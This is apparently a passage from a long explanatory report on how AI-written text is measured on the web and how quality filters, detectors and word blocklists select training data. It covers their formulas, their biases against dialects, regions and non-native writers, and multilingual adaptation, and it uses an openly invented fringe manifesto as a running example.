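| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | Yes, if the detector flags it |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, mid-2025 | 35% | Only if the site was new, and judged by one paragraph |
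| He, Govindan and colleagues | Sites with at least 15 suitable pages, early 2026 | 20.9% | No, because he wrote the first draft |

### Changes in content and tone

Dolezal and colleagues also asked whether the web's content had changed as the AI share rose. For each of six common beliefs about AI text, they checked whether a measurable feature of each month's sample rose or fell with that month's AI share.

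The researchers found evidence for two of the beliefs, that pages became more alike in meaning and more positive in tone. In a direct comparison, AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were. AI pages had an average positivity score of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the others. The researchers found no significant link between the AI share and factual errors, wordiness, the number of outbound links or uniformity of style, although 83% of the Americans they surveyed agreed that individual writing styles are disappearing.

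These results rest on fewer than three dozen monthly samples, and the web changed in many other ways over the same period. Subject matter could explain part of both effects. If businesses use AI mainly for sales copy, AI pages will be cheerful and similar to each other even if the model doesn't tend to write that way. The evidence on style is also weak because the measure only counts the three-character sequences that two pages share.

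The accuracy result has little bearing on fringe text because human fact-checkers looked up specific claims, such as dates and statistics, and the procedure excluded opinions and predictions. In *The Tidal Charter*, they could have checked the tide tables, but they would not have examined the argument for timing elections by the moon.

### Detector errors on unusual and non-native writing

The best-known failure of AI detectors is mistaking the work of people writing in a second language for AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes an experiment in which seven detectors together misjudged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity, a measure of how hard the words are to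 predict. Writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose predictable words, as language models do. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the detectors became less likely to flag them, even though AI had now edited them.

Later work shows that the size of this problem depends on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. On manuscripts written before ChatGPT, false-alarm rates ranged from zero, for Binoculars, to 100%. The study also tested versions corrected by native-speaking editors, which changed the polish but kept the author and argument the same. Editing cut one detector's false-alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Open Pangram was not among the 13, so these rates cannot be applied to the web estimates.

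There is little evidence on other unusual writing. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums as AI-generated, and 1.5% of those from general forums. The difference is small, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. Predictability does not explain the difference, since the posts from autism forums were, if anything, slightly less predictable.

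No study here tested detectors on manifestos, but their known errors suggest how they might misclassify them. The pilot's coined words make his text less predictable, so a detector based on perplexity could miss a chatbot's contribution. Familiar passages are more predictable, and He, Govindan and colleagues found that their method classed a site hosting the Bible as machine-written, probably because language models have seen that text so often in training. A religious tract that quotes scripture at length could be misclassified for the same reason.

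Co-written text is another difficulty for detectors. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 94% of 258 texts that recruited authors had written with AI, while Binoculars flagged 34%. Catching more of these texts also seems to lead to more false alarms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays from before ChatGPT. Both very rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but Pangram's false alarms became much more common when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label. "Mixed" would be the correct label for a page like the pilot's.

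### Why nobody has counted the manifestos

These figures estimate AI use without separating fringe text from other text, because detectors respond to how a text is written and the researchers did not classify what it argues. A fringe manifesto and a page of plumbing advice count equally if a chatbot rewrote both. Multiplying the number of manifestos by 24% would not give the number written with AI, because nobody knows how many manifestos there are, and their writers may use AI far more or far less than other writers do.

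Counting the fringe pages written with AI would require a definition of "fringe" that different readers could apply to the same pages and mostly agree on. It would also require a very large random sample, because such pages are probably rare. Suppose that one page in 10,000 is a manifesto. Visokay and colleagues scored about 72,000 pages per snapshot, so each snapshot's sample would include about seven manifestos. Estimating the AI share among manifestos to within five percentage points would take nearly 400 of them, which would mean sampling nearly four million pages from a single snapshot.

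People cannot read four million pages, so a classifier would have to pick out candidates. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would wrongly select about 720 ordinary pages for every seven manifestos, so people would have to check the selected pages. They would also have to check a sample of the rejected pages to see what the classifier had missed. Researchers would then need to measure the AI detector's errors on this kind of writing. They could estimate its false-alarm rate by running it on manifestos from before 2022, and its miss rate by running it on copies rewritten by a current chatbot.

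Even then, the count would cover only what Common Crawl can reach, which probably leaves out most of the recent posts on Reddit. Spiral manifestos might still be the easiest kind to start with because, unlike home-made theories and political tracts, they share a vocabulary that researchers could search for across whole snapshots.

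## How quality filters score a document

Developers mainly use four kinds of quality filter to choose web pages for training: simple rules, a measure of how closely a page's wording follows Wikipedia's, classifiers trained on examples of good text, and classifiers that imitate a large language model's ratings. Each kind has a different standard of good text, so a manifesto can do well on one and badly on another.

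### Rules

Many open pipelines reuse DeepMind's rules for MassiveText, which require a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words, at least 80% of which contain a letter. The rules also remove pages with a symbol-to-word ratio above 0.1 for either hash signs or ellipses.

The stop-word rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight very common ones: "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Almost any page of English sentences passes, however strange its contents, while a list of product names or a page in Turkish usually fails. Repetition rules measure how much of a page consists of duplicated lines, paragraphs or word sequences.

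These simple tests remove a lot of text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied them separately to a random sample of Common Crawl. The stop-word rule kept 50.4% of the text, and the repetition rules kept 45.3%. A full set of such filters, including one for English, kept 13%.

The limits can look arbitrary, and Penedo and colleagues tried to choose some of FineWeb's more systematically. They computed over 50 statistics for two sets of pages from the same 2013 snapshot. The poorer set was what remained after deduplication across all snapshots, and it was heavy with adverts. Where a statistic differed between the sets, they set a limit that would mostly remove pages like those in the poorer set. This gave them 16 candidate rules, which they tested by training models on the filtered text.

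"The FineWeb Datasets" settles on three filtering rules. A page fails if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. The rules favor text laid out in sentences and paragraphs, so a manifesto in free verse, with short unpunctuated lines, would fail because of its layout.

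Whether the harbour pilot's refrain gets *The Tidal Charter* filtered out depends on the exact limit. The manifesto has about 54,000 characters. If it has twelve chapters, each with a 100-character refrain, duplicated lines make up about 2% of the text, well under the 10% limit. But the paper's list of tested rules gives this limit as 1%, which would make the filter remove the whole manifesto.

FineWeb also adopts most of the rules from C4, an older open corpus, including one that drops any page with a curly bracket. The rule is a crude way to remove stray program code, but code for typesetting formulas uses curly brackets too. If text extraction leaves that code in, a single equation could get a physics page dropped, whether its theory is fringe or sound.

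### Perplexity under a Wikipedia model

Perplexity depends on the wording itself. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019), in *CCNet*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia in each of 48 languages and used these models to score web pages. Each is a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of a token from the four tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

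where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second, and so on. If every token had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50, as though the model were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time.

Because the formula averages logarithms, a few very surprising tokens can raise perplexity a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one token in ten belongs to a word the pilot coined, and that the model gives each of these tokens a probability of one in a million. The perplexity rises from 50 to about 135, although the rest of the text is as predictable as before.

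Wenzek and colleagues split the pages in each language into three equal parts by perplexity. Journalism and other well-written text tended to fall in the lowest third, while lists of keywords had high perplexity. But some valid text, such as chatty blog comments and specialist forums full of jargon, also fell in the highest third because its vocabulary was so unlike Wikipedia's. Text written in a dialect can score high for the same reason.

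For this reason Wenzek and colleagues removed nothing on the basis of the score, but CC-100, a later corpus built with the same software, keeps only text with low perplexity. There is some evidence that this helps. Word representations trained on the lowest-perplexity third of English pages solved 77.9% of a standard set of word analogies, compared with 62.0% for the highest third. However, many of these analogies involve encyclopedic facts, such as capital cities, so the test probably favours text that resembles an encyclopedia.

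### Classifiers trained on good examples

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the quality classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 language model. Its examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books and WebText, a set of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Its ordinary examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages. A manifesto linked in a Reddit post with a high enough score could therefore have been one of the examples of good text.

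The classifier counts the words on a page, multiplies each count by a learned weight, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. For each document, OpenAI then drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, where most draws are small and a few are large. It kept the document if the number was greater than 1 − score, so there was no fixed cut-off.

The textbook Pareto distribution starts at 1, which would let every document through. The software that OpenAI used, NumPy, has a version that starts at 0, and the chance that a draw exceeds x is (1 + x)^−α. OpenAI set α to 9. Substituting 1 − score for x gives

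chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−9

A document that scores 0 still has about a 0.2% chance of being kept. The chance is about 0.3% for a score of 0.1, 2.6% for a score of 0.5, and 42% for a score of 0.9.

Brown and colleagues chose this rule to keep mostly high-scoring documents but also some unlike their good examples. Of 10,000 manifestos scoring 0.1 each, about 31 would have passed. Filtering and deduplication reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. Training used less than half of the remaining text, so GPT-3 would have been trained on about 14 of the 31 manifestos.

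Later recipes mostly rank documents and keep the best. For the DCLM corpus, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier built with fastText, a simple and very fast program. The program learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. To score a page, it averages all their vectors into one vector v and computes

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·v + b)))

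where w is a learned list of weights, w·v multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results, and b is a learned constant. If w·v + b is 1, the score is 0.73, and if it is −1, the score is 0.27.

Since v is an average, each word has the same effect on the score wherever it appears on the page. Word order matters only within neighbouring pairs, so the classifier cannot follow an argument. A coined word that never appeared in the training examples has no learned vector of its own, so it probably changes the score very little, which is very different from its effect on perplexity.

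Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 200,000 good examples and 200,000 random web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers largely written by language models. The rest came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example paired a question with its most popular answer, which needed a score of at least 5.

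This choice of good examples made a large difference. Models trained on the top 10% of pages averaged 41.0 on a set of benchmarks, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. With a mixture like GPT-3's as the good examples, the average was 37.5, and with Wikipedia alone it was 35.7. Keeping the top 20% instead of the top 10% lowered the average from 41.0 to 38.7. Ai2 was much more lenient for Olmo 3 and removed only the bottom 40%.

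Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of filter, using smaller models. The average score was 30.2 with the fastText classifier, 29.0 with perplexity filtering, and 28.6 with a filter that used a language model to check whether each page was suitable. It was 27.5 with no further filter after the rules, and only 26.1 when they selected the pages with the highest PageRank. An obscure personal site like the pilot's is therefore not at a disadvantage under the DCLM recipe just because few people link to it.

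### Classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings

For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues wanted pages of educational value. They had Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 by adding up points:

| Points | What the page has to offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts |
| 2 | Some educational content, even if disorganised or incoherent |
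| 3 | A coherent introduction to concepts from school curricula |
| 4 | Clear, consistent writing, like a textbook chapter for young pupils |
| 5 | Outstanding teaching material, with detailed reasoning that is easy to follow |

The researchers specified school-level knowledge in the instructions to keep the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers. Llama also had to justify each rating in up to 100 words.

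Rating all of FineWeb this way would have taken a great deal of compute, so the researchers approximated Llama's ratings with a method that needed less. They used an existing model to turn each page into a vector, then fitted a linear formula on 410,000 of the rated pages to predict Llama's rating from the vector. They rounded the predictions and kept pages with a 3 or higher, so a prediction just over 2.5 was enough.

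On the other 50,000 pages, the imitation had an F1 score of 82% at this cut-off. F1 combines the share of selected pages that Llama had also rated 3 or higher with the share of all pages rated 3 or higher by Llama that the imitation found. The score measures agreement with Llama, so it does not show whether a teacher would have chosen the same pages.

The filter kept 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens to make FineWeb-Edu. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised models' scores from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and from 33% to 37% on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. FineWeb-Edu also has a larger share of pages on education and on history, culture and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel.

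Penedo and colleagues also tested how well models trained on each version predicted text from other sources. The FineWeb model did better on 4chan, the social network Gab and forums of the "manosphere", online communities centred on men's grievances. The educational filter therefore probably removed much writing in the style of those sites. But the FineWeb model also did better on ordinary web text, so this is weak evidence that the filter singles out fringe views.

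### One passage in three versions

The following invented passages all come from *The Tidal Charter*. The pilot's first draft reads:

> And I say AGAIN the moonclock is the one honest clock, and the Ministers have unlearned it, because a debt signed at neap is a crooked debt, ask any pilot, ask my father, who drowned owing nothing to nobody and knew the tidewise reckoning better than the lot of them.

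A chatbot tidies it up:

> Modern societies schedule debts and elections by an arbitrary calendar. A lunar calendar would be more natural. This chapter explains how the tides work and how they influence financial decisions, and outlines three steps governments can take.

The pilot also makes a version mostly out of symbols:

> ☾ ≈≈≈ ☾ // DEBT ⊘ NEAP … // ☾ = ☾ // VOTE ⊕ SPRING … // ≈≈≈ ☾ …

The table illustrates how filters might score each version if it continued in the same style for a whole page. These results are reasoned guesses, and no filter has scored the passages.

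| Filter | First draft | AI rewrite | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Probably passes | Passes | Fails |
| Wikipedia perplexity | High | Fairly low | Extremely high |
| GPT-3's classifier | Low score | Middling score | Low score |
| DCLM's classifier | Low or middling score | High score | Hard to predict |
| FineWeb-Edu's classifier | About 1 | 2 or 3 | 0 |

The first draft is full of stop words and ordinary punctuation, so it could fail the rules only because of its capitals or a strict repetition limit. Its perplexity is high because it uses words like "moonclock" and because Wikipedia contains few sentences about a drowned father. DCLM's classifier might rate it more favorably, because the coined words would barely affect its score and popular Reddit answers are often chatty and written in the first person.

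The rewrite makes the same argument about the moon, but its wording is much closer to the good examples. Half of DCLM's good examples are answers to instructions, and the rewrite reads like one. Under GPT-3's rule, raising the page's score from 0.1 to 0.5 would make it about eight times as likely to be kept. The rewrite is less certain to get a 3 from the educational classifier, because timing debts by the tides isn't taught in schools, but a chapter that began with a correct account of how tides work could well get that rating.

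The symbols fail several rules because few of the "words" contain a letter, there are no stop words, and there are too many ellipses. These rules run before DCLM's classifier, so the classifier would probably never score the page. If it did, it might not reject the page reliably, because with so few familiar words to average, the score would depend heavily on words like "debt" and "vote".

### What a classifier's score measures

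A filter that improves benchmark results does not necessarily select the pages people consider good. Li and colleagues had 16 AI graduate students and professors label 499 documents as useful or not useful for training, with three people labelling each document. The labellers agreed with one another 71% of the time on average. The filter that prompted a language model about each page matched their labels unusually well, but it produced worse training data than several fastText classifiers that matched the labels less closely. The fastText classifiers that produced the best and worst training data matched the labels about equally well.

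Even if these scores don't track human judgement, they might measure how closely a page resembles the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested this common explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* and found that it is at best half right. They trained models with 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on increasingly selective portions of a web corpus, and repeated this with several sets of good examples. They measured how well each model answered school science questions and how well it predicted the good examples.

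Stricter filtering generally improved the answers. If it did so by making the training data more like the good examples, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting those examples. But with most sets of examples, they improved at first and then got worse. With two sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

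The explanation lies in what a classifier learns. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, gives a document the score

score = p_good / (p_good + p_web)

where p_good is how likely such a document is among the good examples and p_web is how likely it is on the web. A high score therefore requires a document to be common among the good examples relative to the web. Suppose that recipes make up 2% of the good examples and 10% of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1% and 0.1%. Recipes are twice as common as physics problems among the good examples, but they score 0.17 and the physics problems score 0.91.

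In effect, the classifier filters the good examples as well as the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* divided one set of good examples into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering made models steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The top group was also the most similar to the benchmark questions, which would explain why the models' answers improved. The paper's plain-language summary describes the removal of part of the reference data as unintentional.

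Filtered data can train a better model than the examples that guided the filter. Nait Saada and colleagues used a classifier to select the top 20% of the web corpus as a reference set large enough to train on. They then trained a second classifier with that set as the good examples and kept the 1% of documents it scored highest. A model trained on the reference set answered 50.1% of the questions correctly, and one trained on that 1% answered 53.8%.

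None of this shows that the scores measure quality, and the researchers doubt that they do. They propose a test that any measure of quality should pass. If one set of documents is cleaner than another, a model trained on the clean set should predict even the dirty set better than a model trained on the dirty set does. This can happen because clean text is easier to learn from, although with perfect training no model would beat one trained on the same kind of text as the test.

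The researchers first checked the test on text they had deliberately damaged by shuffling the words in some documents. The test mostly worked as expected, since training on less damaged text also helped with more damaged text, but it failed for the classifier's scores. When they divided the web corpus into bands by score, some middle bands were better to train on than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, possibly because they were more varied.

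The scores also depended on irrelevant features, such as length. One set of good examples, OpenOrca, consists of AI-written answers that are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the researchers chose similarly short web pages as the ordinary examples. A classifier with the same flaw would give *The Tidal Charter* a lower score just because it is 9,000 words long.

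Nait Saada and colleagues use a demanding test of quality. A reader might reasonably consider an encyclopedia better than a forum without expecting it to help a model predict forum posts. The experiments also used small models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Still, the case against treating the score as a general measure of quality is strong, because the length bias and the poor match with the good examples also support it. They conclude that classifier filtering is useful mainly for removing bad data and for matching the training data to benchmarks.

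Scores for idiosyncratic text are probably much less reliable than scores for a recipe or a news report. A manifesto in a private vocabulary is rare both among the good examples and on the web, so its score is a ratio of two tiny numbers. Because the classifier was trained on almost nothing like it, the score depends on whatever familiar features remain, such as length, tone or a few common words.

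### Whether larger models still need filters

All these filters date from a time when developers could train on only a fraction of the available web text and wanted the best of it. Mohri and colleagues asked what happens when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models on each for many passes. DCLM's full pipeline left only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens.

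The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did best on filtered text throughout. But models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models also benefited from extra documents with their words in random order, perhaps because a page that mentions both France and Paris still links the two when its words are scrambled.

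The result is unlikely to change practice soon. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on a full 240-trillion-token crawl without filters could become the best choice at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly three million times what GPT-3 needed. Their main measure was how well models predicted ordinary web pages, educational pages and synthetic text, so a model could do well on it and still have absorbed some of the pilot's views about the moon.

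Mohri and colleagues mention that false content that looks just like high-quality writing could harm even a large model. They did not find large amounts of it in Common Crawl, but the DCLM version they sampled contains only pages from before 2023, when few people had a chatbot to polish their writing.

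## Which dialects, regions and languages filters remove

Quality filters remove some groups' writing more often than others', although they have no information about who wrote a page. The features that can lower a manifesto's score, such as unusual spelling or a first-person voice, are also common in dialect and amateur writing. Three audits have measured what filters keep and remove. None included training a model on the filtered text, so they don't show how the filtering affects a model.

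### School newspapers

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier from OpenAI's description. They ran the replica on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suited this test because they share a genre but come from different places, and the researchers could match each school to census data on the surrounding area.

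Articles from larger schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher. The researchers used 968 of the schools to estimate the effect of each factor with the others held constant. The average score rose by one percentage point for every 14-point rise in the urban share of the population, every 17-point rise in the share of adults with degrees, or every doubling of home values.

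These effects are small individually, but they add up. By the study's estimates, articles from a school in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000 would score about 12 points higher on average than articles from a school in a fully rural county where the figures are 20% and $100,000. Under GPT-3's selection rule, an increase of that size, from 0.20 to 0.32, would nearly double an article's chance of selection, from 0.50% to 0.94%.

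However, the school and neighbourhood factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. The main comparison of schools also doesn't account for the articles' topics, which have a larger effect. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Rural newspapers may score lower partly because they print fewer pieces about national politics. The filter would still remove more rural writing, but because of its subject matter rather than its language.

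### Ten million self-descriptions

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) covered far more of the web. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used that page to infer whether the site belonged to a person or an organisation, what the person did, and which country the site came from. They then tested how ten filters treated another page from each site: four quality classifiers trained on different sets of good examples, a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia, the Gopher rules, and four language identifiers.

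For most of the filters that give scores, they simulated two policies, one that removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and one that kept only the highest-scoring 10%. The classifier modelled on GPT-3's placed 33% of home inspectors' pages in the bottom tenth and 38% of news correspondents' pages in the top tenth. The favoured occupations changed with the filter:

| Filter | Roles it favoured | Roles it disfavoured |
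|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-style classifier | Correspondents, game developers | Home inspectors, estate agents |
| Classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | Game developers, data scientists | Home inspectors, estate agents |
| Classifier trained on Wikipedia | Sopranos, conductors | Wedding planners, home inspectors |
| Wikipedia perplexity | Law clerks, litigators | Jewellery designers, lighting designers |
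| Gopher rules | Counsellors, hypnotherapists | Jewellery designers, production designers |

All of these filters except the Gopher rules also tended to give lower scores to pages linked to less prestigious occupations, although the relationship was weak.

All ten filters favoured individuals over organisations, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. The Gopher rules, for example, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. Many organisations are shops whose pages are largely product lists, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, because nearly all the filters still favoured individuals when the researchers compared sites on the same topic. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, and contained fewer common English words. The harbour pilot's personal site therefore has a slight advantage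 over a company's, even if his first-person style lowers its score by a few points.

Region had the largest effect on the language identifiers. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Manufacturers' sites account for part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a low-scoring topic about equipment. But all four identifiers still gave Asian sites the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers adjusted for topic and length. These figures probably understate the loss, because the study included only pages that fastText, one of the four identifiers, had already scored as more likely than not to be English.

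### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, which many but not all African Americans speak. Its features include the habitual "be", as in "He be driving", and leaving out "is", as in "He at home". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, using a classifier that other researchers had trained on tweets.

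The dialect was rare in every corpus. The classifier assigned it to 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, about 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter therefore appears to have reduced the dialect's share of FineWeb roughly thirtyfold.

These percentages are uncertain because the classifier is often wrong. Three native speakers examined 1,054 texts, mostly ones from the C4 corpus that it had labelled as African American Language. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts where the classifier was least confident and in only 23% of those where it was most confident. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or the names of rappers. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with these features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some were posts in which companies imitated the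 dialect to sell things.

Deas and colleagues also compared how 16 filters scored texts in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen gave the African American texts lower scores. But the researchers chose texts that the dialect classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence. If its errors in this corpus resemble those in C4, fewer than a third of the African American texts contained the dialect. The lower scores may be partly due to mislabelled lists of keywords, which any quality filter should score low.

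A second test used material of known origin. Most of the filters ranked transcripts of conversations with African American speakers above rap lyrics, and tweets also ranked above lyrics. Such transcripts are scarce online, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of training data more than filtering does.

### Word blocklists

C4's developers removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that this blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English.

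That audit used the same dialect classifier as Deas and colleagues, so it has the same weakness. Rap lyrics often contain words on the blocklist, so counting them as African American Language would exaggerate the filter's effect on everyday speech. Lyrics probably explain only part of the gap, though. In the version of C4 without the blocklist, nearly 15% of the documents labelled as African American Language shared substantial passages with known lyrics. This is a minimum because the lyrics collection was incomplete.

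The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless material. In a sample of 100,000 excluded documents, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual, while other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. The blocklist was especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 excluded documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of those with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex marriage or dating.

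*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested C4's list and three other filters for harmful content on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences that at least one of the four flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. These rates exclude sentences that passed all four filters, so they don't show what share of all such mentions the list would remove. Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read, but that figure is also hard to generalise because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

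How much text a word list removes depends heavily on which words are in it. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) reports that a different list, made up of racist and misogynist slurs, removed less than 1% of sentences, as did every harmful-content classifier it tested. Both kinds of filter affected women more than any other group.

### Good examples, language identifiers and topics

A quality classifier's scores depend on the examples its developers chose. Gururangan and colleagues looked at an open copy of the Reddit-linked pages that GPT-3's developers used as good examples. In that copy, 1% of the websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the *New York Times*. Reddit users in 2016 were 71% male and mostly young. The classifier would therefore learn to give higher scores to text on subjects that these users shared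 and text in the house styles of a few newsrooms.

However, filters that use formal writing as good examples do not always score dialect lower. In *Data Caricatures*, three filters did not score African American texts lower, and two of them had Wikipedia among their good examples.

Most widely used language identifiers recognise a language by short sequences of letters, so spellings such as "dat" or "gon" probably make a page look less English. Deas and colleagues found that language filters were among those that scored African American texts lower. Lucy and colleagues examined paragraphs that identifiers had classed as non-English on sites outside the main English-speaking countries. Some were in English but full of local names and products. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its text in translation. A filter that gives such a page a single score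 can remove its English text too.

Filters can also use topic as a proxy for quality. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a web corpus into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. Matching the FineWeb-Edu filter's proportions of topics and formats, without using the filter to choose individual pages, achieved up to 84% of its improvement on benchmarks. The same experiment with DCLM's classifier recovered much less, so that classifier must respond more to differences between pages with the same topic and format.

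Gururangan and colleagues used their replica of GPT-3's quality filter to score 12,100 exam essays by learners of English. The essay question had a very large effect on the scores, which correlated only weakly (0.12) with the examiners' marks. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored far higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, which tended to draw on personal experience. Such a filter could remove much of the text from a community that writes mostly about family, work or local events, even if that text were in entirely standard English.

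### Adapting filters to other languages

Filtering rules designed for English can fail in other languages. On average, German words are longer than English ones and Chinese words are shorter, so a single limit on word length cannot suit both. *Fanar* (2025), a report on an Arabic-centred AI system, includes a high-quality Arabic article that failed one of C4's rules.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, built a pipeline that sets its own limits for each of more than 1,000 languages. It first decides how confident the language identifier must be before it keeps a page. For each language, it takes the confidence scores of all pages assigned to that language and sets

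threshold = median − standard deviation

with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. Suppose that a widely used language has a median of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its threshold is 0.85. A language that the identifier often confuses with a neighbour might have a median of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, which gives 0.20, so the minimum of 0.3 applies. A single threshold of 0.65, like the one Olmo 3 uses for English, would remove most of the second language. Even 0.3 can be strict, since for Swahili it removes almost 65% of the pages.

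The stop-word rule also adapts to each language. The pipeline lists the words that exceed a set frequency in reference texts, so the length of the list varies. English, for example, needs only "the" where German needs "der", "die" and "das". For the other rules, Penedo and colleagues compared several ways of adapting the English limits to other languages. One sets each limit to remove the same share of text as the English limit removes from English. They tested the methods by training 207 small models in nine languages and chose the best method for each group of rules. Models trained on FineWeb2 did better than those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of 14 languages, although some corpora that specialists had built for a single language were better still.

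For the smallest languages, the main difficulty is finding any suitable text. Sometimes more than 90% of the pages that the language identifier labelled as a small language were in a larger, related one, so the FineWeb2 pipeline also looks for words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 70% of them, more than half the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. This is partly because little else is online, and partly because the identifier often learned these languages from Bible translations and may not recognise everyday writing.

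### Whether this exports an English idea of quality

Quality classifiers need good examples, which many languages lack. Two studies from 2026 therefore transfer classifiers from one language to another. Both use an existing model that assigns similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, even when the texts are in different languages.

In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and used it to filter French. A model trained on the selected French pages averaged 41.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for a classifier trained on French and 39.5% with no quality classifier. The difference between the two classifiers is too small to matter, because French results can shift by 0.8 points depending on which examples the classifier is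 trained on. It is still striking that the Nordic classifier worked on French. The researchers cannot tell whether it detected something general about good writing or only the layout of Wikipedia articles and chatbot answers, which look alike in any language.

In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) applied an English standard of quality directly to other languages. They used a language model to translate about five million web pages from 100 languages into English, scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, and trained a new classifier to predict those scores from the original text. A Basque page gets a high score if the new classifier predicts that FineWeb-Edu's classifier would rate its English translation as educational.

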